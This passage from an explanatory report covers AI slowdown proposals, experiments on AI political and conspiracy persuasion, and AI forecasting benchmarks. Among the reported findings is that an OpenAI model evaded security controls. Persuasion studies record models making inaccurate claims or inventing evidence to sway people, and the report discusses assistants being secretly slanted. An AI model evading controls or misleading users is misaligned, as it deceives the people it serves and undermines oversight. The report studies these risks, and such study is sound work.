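The leaders of several rival companies supported him, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Governments were less welcoming. Alberto reported that President Trump refused to slow down and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). In early November, ABC News reported one group's claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

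Anthropic took a more concrete step on 30 November, when it put off the main training of its next model until at least January, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The company would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. OpenAI, which had delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them evaded security controls, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

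These steps are small compared with the problem. The delay is at least six weeks, about a third of a four-month doubling, and smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) noted. If a company finished a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by at most 12 per cent, and by less if older models continued the research. Amodei wants a law with an initial wait of roughly 60 to 90 days, which could add half to three-quarters of a cycle. The article's Chinese edition, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, noted that OpenAI had not said who should enforce its limits, and that an agreement between competitors to slow down might count as an illegal cartel.

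Some observers doubt the companies' motives. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, argued that an endlessly expensive race is hard to sell to investors. A slowdown that suited the companies could still benefit the public, but they might abandon it once it no longer suited them. Amodei himself thinks only a law can ensure companies generally comply.

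Events so far give some support to Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's view that speeding up protective tools takes less agreement than slowing dangerous ones. Forethought adds in its appendices that competitors can replace anyone who stops. Anthropic showed that a company can delay its own training, but a delay does not slow its rivals.

A slowdown would also leave in place the persuasive models that campaigns already use. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought withholding new models from the public was more likely than slower research. Withholding them could widen the gap between the advice available inside AI companies and the advice available to everyone else. Reasoning tools would usually become more valuable in a slowdown, because they would have longer to build a track record before better models replaced them.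 People who can influence legislation or a leading AI company may well do more good by working on the pace of AI, but most people who could build a good fact-checker don't have that influence.

### Whether the tools could hasten dangerous AI

Better reasoning tools might help developers build dangerous AI sooner, which gives anyone who wants AI to slow down a further reason to be wary of building them. According to the appendices, this effect is very small for some tools. A system that helps countries negotiate, for example, has little to do with making AI more capable. It might speed up progress by attracting investment to AI, but it might also slow progress by drawing talented people away from work on more powerful models.

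Tools that automate research are different, because methods that work in one field may spread to others. The test proposed in the appendices compares the benefit of having the tool earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if advanced AI came later. The appendices contain no figures, and people who disagree about the value of delay will reach different answers. The answer can also change over time, because going without a protective tool becomes more harmful as AI does more of the world's important work.

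MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, however, that an earlier start could sometimes be safer. If researchers found the easy improvements in algorithms now, fewer would remain for AI to find all at once, and progress might be slower at its peak. Getting this policy wrong would be dangerous, because it gives up time to prepare in exchange for an uncertain reduction in peak speed.

The worry should affect which tools people choose to build. A method that let models improve their own reasoning with more computation could make AI much more powerful in general, while collecting examples of misleading quotations would do little. Finnveden leaves research on training models with AI-written text to others, partly because he thinks it would be so useful for AI capabilities. Projects that do best on his computation test may therefore need the most caution.

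## How persuasive AI is and whether it favours the truth

The need for tools against persuasive AI depends on how persuasive AI already is. Researchers measured this between late 2024 and late 2026 in experiments on about a hundred thousand people. The results support some of the pessimists' fears, but nearly all the results come from paid participants, and it isn't clear how well they apply to elections or ministers' decisions.

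### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, volunteers read a policy statement, for example that Britain should raise its tax on fuel, and rate their agreement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign each volunteer either to talk with an AI system that argues for the policy or to join a control group, which might chat with an AI about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. If the first group ends at 60 on average and the control group at 50, the effect is 10 percentage points. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups almost certainly comes from the conversation.

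A 10-point effect is a shift along the scale, not the share of volunteers who changed sides. If every volunteer moved from 20 to 30, they would all still oppose the policy, so some studies also report how many people support it before and after. Many researchers contact the volunteers again weeks or months later, because a change of mind that lasts until polling day matters more than one that fades within days.

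### Why chatbots persuade

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average version of the AI shifted people's views by 9.4 points. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, people kept 36 to 42 per cent of the original change.

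In the larger of two studies, GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. The other, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found no clear gain from interaction or from tailoring messages to the reader. Tailoring also made little difference in the larger study, where giving the AI personal information added less than half a point. These results weaken the fear that AI will find each person's psychological weak spot, but the systems knew only a few facts about each volunteer, and a personal assistant would know far more.

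Training made more difference than size. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model made it about 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also had models write at least a dozen replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,000 earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to persuade. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore build a highly persuasive model without access to the best ones or permission from their developers.

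Of the eight strategies the researchers gave the models, offering facts and evidence worked best. It had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective than that instruction. Across the study, versions of the AI that made more checkable claims tended to persuade more.

They also tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but when one version of GPT-4o followed the facts-and-evidence strategy, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people by 15.9 points, and about 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average.

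When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it said more false things but persuaded no better. The falsehoods are more likely a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it, perhaps because a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of good ones. Training that rewarded persuasion slightly reduced accuracy in the open models, which supports Finnveden's worry that persuasion will improve before accuracy. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate but no more persuasive, so developers can improve one without the other.

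### Voters in three elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during real campaigns. The figures here come from a summary on the health website The Doctor Will See You Now. Two months before the 2024 American election, more than 2,300 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the shifts were about ten points.

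About a third of the original change in opinion remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. The experiments measured what people told researchers, not how they voted, and the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The chatbots were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*), even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. Telling chatbots to be truthful therefore does not guarantee that rival campaigns' chatbots will be equally accurate.

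### AI against professional persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026 and since revised, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human. On ten British policy questions, AI moved people by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 7.2 for the best performers from a persuasion tournament.

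The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points. They had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, and the best persuader would win £1,000. Before a second round, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be chance, and the AI stayed about four points ahead. None of the 275 humans in these rounds was more persuasive than the AI was on average.

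The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can say. It sent 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. The lead might therefore be smaller by phone, where nobody can take in 300 words at once, though *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that AI also shifts opinions by voice.

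AI beat the debaters by four points, but the debaters themselves managed nearly ten, so this is not clearly super-persuasion. The gap was larger in the last of the four studies, in which people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a control group, and AI increased it by 21 pence. However, a pound that someone has just received is easy to give away, and four and a half months later neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new donation.

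The changes in opinion also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Whether AI can persuade people of falsehoods

Early results on conspiracy theories were encouraging. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent, and that the effect lasted for at least two months. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that these conversations also worked when people thought the AI was human. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large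 language models* (2026) found that the method also worked on new theories about the first attempt to assassinate Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, and that the effect did not differ reliably between political parties. This is relevant to a period of rapid change because many of the claims people have to judge will be new.

These studies could not show whether the AI persuaded people because it was right or because it argued well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for or against it. A fact-checking system rated 91 per cent of the theories as false. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing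 for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. OpenAI's ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards, had similar effects.

So AI can persuade people of falsehoods, at least when they start out undecided. People also rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative than the one that argued against it, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to the one that promoted it.

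Safeguards helped considerably where they existed. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in the theories by only 4.6 points, but it remained about as effective at arguing against them. In about 15 per cent of conversations, it would no longer argue for the theory at all. Some persuasion remained because an AI can mislead with true statements, for example by listing real government cover-ups to suggest that another one must have happened. In a later experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

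Safeguards like GPT-5.2's protect better against an ordinary assistant misleading its users than against a deliberate campaign to spread falsehoods, which would use a different model or train a small one itself.

### Whether truth has an advantage

Even if AI can persuade people of falsehoods, true claims might still have an advantage when both sides use it. Finnveden calls this advantage asymmetric persuasion. His 2024 article for Forethought cited a test in which the models of the time seemed significantly better at convincing people of true things than of false ones. The conspiracy experiments, which are larger and more recent, found no consistent advantage for true claims in average belief when models were free to lie.

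They did find that the truth had an advantage in two other respects. First, large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against the theory. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved by at least 40 points in that case, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for the theory. The second advantage was in what people were willing to share. Costello and colleagues asked volunteers to write a social media post and say how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by about 24 percentage points. After an AI argued for one, the proportion rose by at most 9 points, which could be due to chance. If people behave this way outside an experiment, many who half-believe a falsehood will not share it.

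Accurate arguments seem to have little persuasive advantage. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought they had heard lies. People can hardly favour accurate claims if they cannot identify them during a conversation.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used puzzles about physics, probability and logic, which have answers that a listener can work out. In one experiment, the AI changed people's answers 81 per cent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 48 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. But the difference was very small in the first conversation, and there was none when the AI stated an answer without discussing it. Across four experiments,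 they found only limited evidence of an advantage for truth, mainly among people who were already confident.

More worryingly, the same experiment showed that an AI could talk people out of correct answers they were confident in. The AI argued for the wrong answer in every conversation, and one group was never told whether their answers were right. In the last conversation, it argued against an answer that they had got right and were about 95 per cent sure of, and 48 per cent of them changed their minds. Among people who had been told the correct answer after each earlier conversation, only 21 per cent did. Forecasts about AI may not get that kind of feedback for years.

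An apparent advantage for truth may also be an advantage for whatever the model already leans towards. *The AI's Poker Face* tested AI arguments about feminism and found that those claiming feminism had not gone far enough were more coherent, and shifted opinions more, than those claiming it had gone too far. The paper suggests that the model's training favours the first view, whatever its merits. If a model refuses to argue for false claims, its developer has to decide which claims are false. That decision matters most when the dispute is about the developer's own systems.

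The GPT-4o results can illustrate how a contest between AIs might turn out. Suppose someone whose belief in a false theory is at 50 talks to one AI arguing for it and one arguing against it, and that the effects simply add up. If neither AI has to be truthful, the ordinary model's effects of +11.9 and −12.9 leave the person at 49. If both must be truthful, +4.6 and −11.0 leave them at about 44. If only the AI arguing against the theory must be truthful, +11.9 and −11.0 leave them at about 51. So that AI loses little persuasive effect by being truthful, but has no real advantage over an untruthful opponent.

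Nobody has shown that the effects add up in this way. The nearest test is the correction that participants received after an AI had promoted a theory. It reduced their belief by 19 points, to below its starting level. But participants had just learned that the first AI had misled them. The second AI could also rebut specific false claims, and the first could not reply. A real propagandist would not admit to misleading people and would respond to the rebuttals.

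The experiments suggest that truth has at most a small built-in advantage when people make up their minds after a single conversation. This advantage may be larger when people get feedback or worry about what others will think of them, and developers can increase it. Optimists about AI and public reasoning might have hoped for more, but the results also contradict the idea that persuasive AI naturally favours lies.

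### From the laboratory to a population

The effect on a population also depends on how many people have the conversation and how long the change lasts. If a conversation moves people by 10 points, 3 per cent of the population are willing to have it, and half the effect lasts, average opinion moves by 10 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.15 points. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Case | Effect in points | Share who hold the conversation | Share of the effect that lasts | Change across the population |
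|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 3% | 50% | 0.15 |
| The most persuasive combination tested in 2025 | 16 | 3% | 50% | 0.24 |
| A well-known presidential candidate | 4 | 3% | 50% | 0.06 |
| As few people respond as to an online advertisement | 10 | 0.9% | 50% | 0.045 |
| People hear the argument from an assistant they already use | 10 | 30% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Ten months later | 10 | 3% | 14% | 0.04 |
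| The conversation takes place just before the vote | 10 | 3% | 100% | 0.3 |

The share of people who have the conversation is the most uncertain and variable input. If 0.15 per cent of ten million voters changed sides, those 15,000 people would change the margin by 30,000 votes, enough to decide a very close referendum but not most elections.

The 0.9 per cent figure comes from Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to chat with an AI about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 wrote at least two messages. In a separate survey experiment, a chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained after five weeks. Combining these results, they estimated that showing the advertisement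 to 130 million Americans would win about 57,000 votes, or 0.04 per cent of the people it reached.

They estimated that a chatbot cost between $48 and $74 per vote won, and a campaign video $100. The comparison favours the chatbot, because they assumed that it would keep its whole effect in real life, while the video would keep only 1 per cent of the effect it had in a survey. They had asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would last and, to be cautious, used the lowest answer. With the median answer, 14 per cent, the video would cost about $7 per vote. Newer models are more persuasive than the ones they tested, but would have to be several times as persuasive to match that.

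Rivals could also weaken a campaign's chatbot by calling it biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that when ChatGPT argued for economists' consensus views against common misconceptions, it persuaded people less if they thought it was politically biased. This effect limits propaganda, but it limits truthful AIs just as much. Labelling the speaker as an AI does not seem to have the same effect, since the chatbot in the immigration experiment was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be a human or an AI.

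An assistant that people already use avoids the problem of getting them to listen. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If 30 per cent of a population heard the same slanted argument from their assistants, and it shifted their views by only 2 points on average, half of which lasted, average opinion across the population would still move by 0.3 points, twice as much as in the starting case. Developers, or anyone who could secretly influence their models, are far better placed to do this than a campaign buying advertisements.

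Repeated conversations could increase the effect, but probably not without limit. If each monthly conversation added 10 points and 40 per cent of the accumulated change survived each month, the total just after a conversation would level off at about 17 points (10 + 4 + 1.6 and so on). It could be higher if part of the change fades more slowly, or lower if people tire of the argument. None of these persuasion experiments tests months of regular use, or the feedback loops between people and AI that Yang and colleagues worry about.

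### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) write that political campaigns and covert influence operations have reportedly started using AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. They cite a report by the American broadcaster NPR, a company's case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, and a September 2026 Anthropic report on misuse of its models. AI also writes a growing share of social media posts, and X users call on xAI's Grok to join political arguments.

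This shows that people use AI to persuade, but not how well they succeed. A company that sells campaign software has reason to publish its successes, and a developer that catches an influence operation can usually count its accounts and messages more easily than the minds it changed. By late 2026, no independent field trial seems to have measured how many votes or lasting opinions AI conversations changed. That is only weak evidence that they had no effect, because a shift of 0.15 points would not show up in ordinary polls or election results.

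A randomised trial during a real campaign would narrow the disagreement. A campaign could use AI to hold text conversations with voters in some districts, send ordinary messages in others, and compare the official results. If the results differed by half a percentage point or more, people who think voters' limited attention will keep AI persuasion small should become more worried. If a trial precise enough to detect a tenth of a point found no effect, pessimists should stop claiming that campaign chatbots are about to swing elections. They could still worry that an AI assistant might mislead a minister, because an election trial wouldn't test that.

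Researchers could test that fear by giving consenting users assistants with slight, randomly chosen leanings and tracking the users' opinions for a year. A lasting shift of 5 points after ordinary use would be more alarming than a 13-point shift after a paid 15-minute session. If the shifts faded within weeks, however often people used the assistant, the pessimists' case would be considerably weaker.

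The dispute over whether AI persuasion favours the truth needs a direct test, in which equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to the same listener, with the order varied and one side free to lie. If the truthful side usually won, AI reasoning tools could rely more on open argument between AI systems. If the sides usually drew, the tools would need some other way to help people recognise the truth, such as checks against primary sources. The test should include true claims that most people reject at first, because in the conspiracy experiments the truth was nearly always the conventional view. An intelligence explosion could produce correct warnings that sound as strange as a conspiracy theory, and those experiments do not show whether AI could persuade people to take such warnings seriously.

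## Whether AI forecasts can guide fast decisions

A good track record could give people a reason to take a strange-sounding warning seriously. Forecasting is one of the few kinds of advice that can build such a record, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. By late 2026, AI systems could forecast elections, prices and company announcements a few months ahead about as well as the best humans, and far more cheaply. In an intelligence explosion, people would also need forecasts about unfamiliar events, untried policies and the more distant future, and there is much less evidence that AI is good at those.

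### From a question to a probability

Suppose the official who received the company head's memo asks an AI system how likely the rival laboratory is to release a much stronger model within six months. The system first has to turn this into a question with a clear answer, such as whether the laboratory will, by 30 June, release a model that scores above a certain level on a named test.

Next, the system looks for evidence. Most forecasting systems are ordinary language models with scaffolding that guides them through the research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system from the start-up Cassi AI that splits a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and filters the results for relevance and date. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus,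 mentions a live test in which one system's error score was 3.6 times as high without web search.

The system also estimates a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. If the laboratory has made such a jump in three of the past ten six-month periods, the base rate is 30 per cent. The model then adjusts this estimate for what is different this time. A new data centre, for example, might raise it to 40 per cent.

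A language model can give a different answer each time, so the system repeats the process, often with models from several companies, and combines the results. For example, if five runs give 30, 35, 40, 40 and 60 per cent, the system might report the median, 40 per cent.

The last step is calibration. When a well-calibrated system gives events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them happen. If a system's past forecasts were too cautious, its developers can use a formula to push new ones away from 50 per cent. A common method, Platt scaling, might in a simple case raise the odds to the power of 1.5. That would turn odds of 4 to 1 (80 per cent) into 8 to 1 (89 per cent), and the official's 40 per cent into 35 per cent.

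AI systems can produce a forecast in minutes. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, described asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a 7 per cent chance and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. A system from another start-up, Preseen, gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, gave 5 to 10 per cent. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody can check these forecasts against the outcome until 2040.

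### How the Brier score works

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose Anna and Ben each forecast three events, of which the first and third happen:

| Event | Outcome | Anna's forecast | Anna's squared gap | Ben's forecast | Ben's squared gap |
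|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model released by June | 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| Chip exports banned by June | 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| AI law passed by June | 1 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Brier score (average) | | | 0.097 | | 0.272 |

Ben was closer than Anna on two of the three events, but one confident mistake left him with a worse score than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50 per cent every time. This is why some developers stop their systems from giving extreme probabilities.

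Scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare, since a forecaster can do well by answering easy questions. ForecastBench, the institute's public test of AI forecasting, therefore adjusts scores for difficulty. It converts the result into a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so that always answering 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without the difficulty adjustment, Anna would score 69 and Ben 48.

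### AI against the best human forecasters

In 2024, researchers were still asking whether AI could forecast as well as an ordinary crowd. Forethought cited two hopeful papers from that year, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, by Halawi and colleagues, and *LLM Ensemble Prediction Capabilities Rival Human Crowd Accuracy*, by Schoenegger and colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that by October 2025 AI had overtaken the typical member of the public but not superforecasters. The best model tested had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better).

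In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 41 per cent of the time. However, the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on the adjustment for the questions' difficulty. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

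Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions quickly and did not work in teams, although teamwork usually improves their results. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its criticisms are reasonable. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results pointed out a bias in the superforecasters' favor. The test compared a single model with the median of a group of superforecasters, and a group's median is usually more accurate than its individual members. This bias matters less now that the leading AI systems also combine several forecasts.

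Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, covering January to April 2026, compares a team of ten AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same 99 questions. The AI team scored 1.25 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had been 20 points behind. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. If the professionals gave that outcome a probability of 70 per cent, a 20-point gap means the AI team gave it about 57 per cent, and a 1.25-point gap means about 69 per cent.

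The professionals still did better than the AI team on 64 per cent of the questions, although the AI team often won by larger margins. Metaculus also found that nine of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system. Adding more AI systems to the team did not close the gap, because teams of more than about ten performed worse as weaker systems joined.

The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars of computing power and data. Each cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, and the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. These results suggest that the best AI systems and the best humans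 are too close to rank on questions that resolve within a few months.

AI may not go on to forecast far better than humans. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that it won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think much of the remaining error comes from randomness in the events, which no forecaster can remove. Parity is consistent with their view, and results from the next year or two should test it. But forecasts that are only as good as those of the best humans would already be valuable to a government with little time if they arrived in ten minutes.

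### What can inflate the scores

Researchers often test forecasting systems on questions about past events so they don't have to wait for results. But a model may have read about the outcome in training, or a web search may turn up an article updated after the event. Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52 per cent gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know things. It also describes a claim by Phan and colleagues that their AI beat a human crowd on 177 past questions, scoring 0.0934 to the crowd's 0.0952. The AI was ahead only after a calibration step that was not applied to the crowd's forecasts, and the result did not hold up on other questions.

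ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid leaks by using questions about events that haven't happened yet. But they have to favour questions that will be settled soon, and many of those are easy or unusually well suited to AI. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices and interest rates, where a computer can quickly analyse decades of figures. In early results as of July 2026, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on these questions.

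The rest of ForecastBench's questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. These would seem to test judgement better, but ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's probability from ten days before the forecast is due. GPT-4.5 largely copied it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis with public code, worked out how well a forecaster would do on these questions by copying alone:

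| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50 per cent | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own runs of ordinary models, without the market's probability | 51.5 |
| The same models, with it | 68.1 |
| Copying the probability exactly | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market probability they had seen. None did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the market probability, came close. A system's forecasts can resemble the market's without being copied from it, since good forecasters should often agree. The ordinary models also had no access to news, so a full forecasting system would probably lose less accuracy than they did without the market probability.

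There is other evidence that AI can beat markets. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* reports a system that did significantly better than a baseline built largely on crowd estimates, though it was tested on past questions. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That is hard to explain by copying, but people hear much more about big winners than about losers, and a system can make money by finding a few badly priced questions without being more accurate than the market on average. Most importantly for the official, there may be no market on her question.

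### Short, medium and long horizons

In his Forethought article, Finnveden divides forecasting by how long it takes to learn the answer. For short-horizon questions, such as those about tomorrow's news, the automatic question generation he favours could produce enough examples for models to learn patterns that nobody could put into words. He expects too few examples for that with medium-horizon questions, which take one to twelve months to resolve, but researchers could still compare ways of reasoning and teach models the ones that work best.

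Finnveden expects no outcome data to train on for questions that take longer than a year to resolve, so developers would have to rely on human judgement of which forecasts seem well reasoned. He would use medium-horizon questions to learn which arguments to trust. He wants people to be able to understand these lessons, such as whether analogies tend to mislead, because a 100,000-word prompt that works for no clear reason might stop working when the horizon changes. He also suggests having a team make an AI adviser as subtly misleading as possible, to see whether the people it advises notice. If those people make terrible forecasts about the next few months, they should not expect to catch a deceptive system's errors about the next decade.

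Some of the missing data might come from past-casting, which tests models trained only on older text by asking them about later events. Finnveden imagines models trained with no data from the last three years, or perhaps the last thirty or even 300. The hard part is dating the text reliably. Halawi and colleagues let their system search only a few websites with trustworthy dates. For very early dates, there may also be too little text to train a capable model, and if a modern AI wrote more to fill the gap, its knowledge of the present could leak into the training data.

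Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked for lessons in old human forecasts that covered ten years or more and found little of value, partly because many were too vague to judge. Skilled forecasters can predict further ahead than others, but their range is still limited. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead.

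An intelligence explosion would make this worse. If a century of technological progress took a decade, a one-year forecast would have to cover about as much technological change as a ten-year forecast does now. Short-horizon questions would still resolve as quickly and keep supplying data, but lessons from last year's questions would go out of date sooner.

### When the past is a poor guide

Metaculus instructs its own AI systems to give extra weight to the status quo, because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice in its tournaments, where 67 per cent of the yes-or-no questions in spring 2026 ended in "no". In an intelligence explosion, however, a system that had built an excellent record by expecting little to change could fail just when people had come to rely on it.

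Forethought notes that base rates help least with some of the most important questions, and that language models often don't know when a question is unlike anything they have seen. In explaining its forecast about colds, for example, FutureSearch called halving them by 2040 an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". The forecast therefore leaves out much of what matters to somebody who thinks such acceleration is likely. The agreement between the two AI systems and the human forecaster would also be less reassuring if all three assumed no such acceleration.

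Forecasters' record on AI progress is a reason for caution. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written in 2026 after conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a few famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of that year. The institute also concluded in 2026 that the median expert in its surveys was substantially underestimating progress.

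One possible defence is that these mistakes had a common cause. Suppose forecasters gave ten AI breakthroughs a 5 per cent chance each, and all ten happened. This would be almost impossible for a well-calibrated forecaster if the breakthroughs were independent, but only a single one-in-twenty surprise if all ten depended on whether AI in general advanced quickly. The defence is fair for any one year, but less convincing when the errors go the same way year after year.

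The other explanation is that superforecasters' usual method, starting from a base rate and adjusting a little, works badly for questions about AI, and extending the trend works better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended the trend in AI scores and predicted that AIs would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. They probably did so in July. By contrast, forecasters on Metaculus gave only a 15 per cent chance that an AI would win the summer cup, and one did. Neither case proves much alone, and trends can change.

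The institute's researchers say that asking an AI forecaster to assume fast AI progress does not fix the problem. The forecaster gives higher numbers for every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply. So for now the official should be most sceptical of AI forecasts that predict nothing dramatic will happen in AI.

### What would happen if

Most decisions require comparing what would happen under different policies. Forecasters call questions that begin with "if" conditional questions. In a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers who spoke to Astral Codex Ten about a year later, in 2026, thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters.

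Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose that inspecting an AI laboratory halves the chance of a serious accident, from 40 per cent to 20 at dangerous laboratories and from 4 per cent to 2 at safe ones. If the government inspects only the dangerous ones, the correct forecasts are 20 per cent for an inspected laboratory and 4 per cent for an uninspected one. An official who compared these numbers would wrongly conclude that inspections cause accidents.

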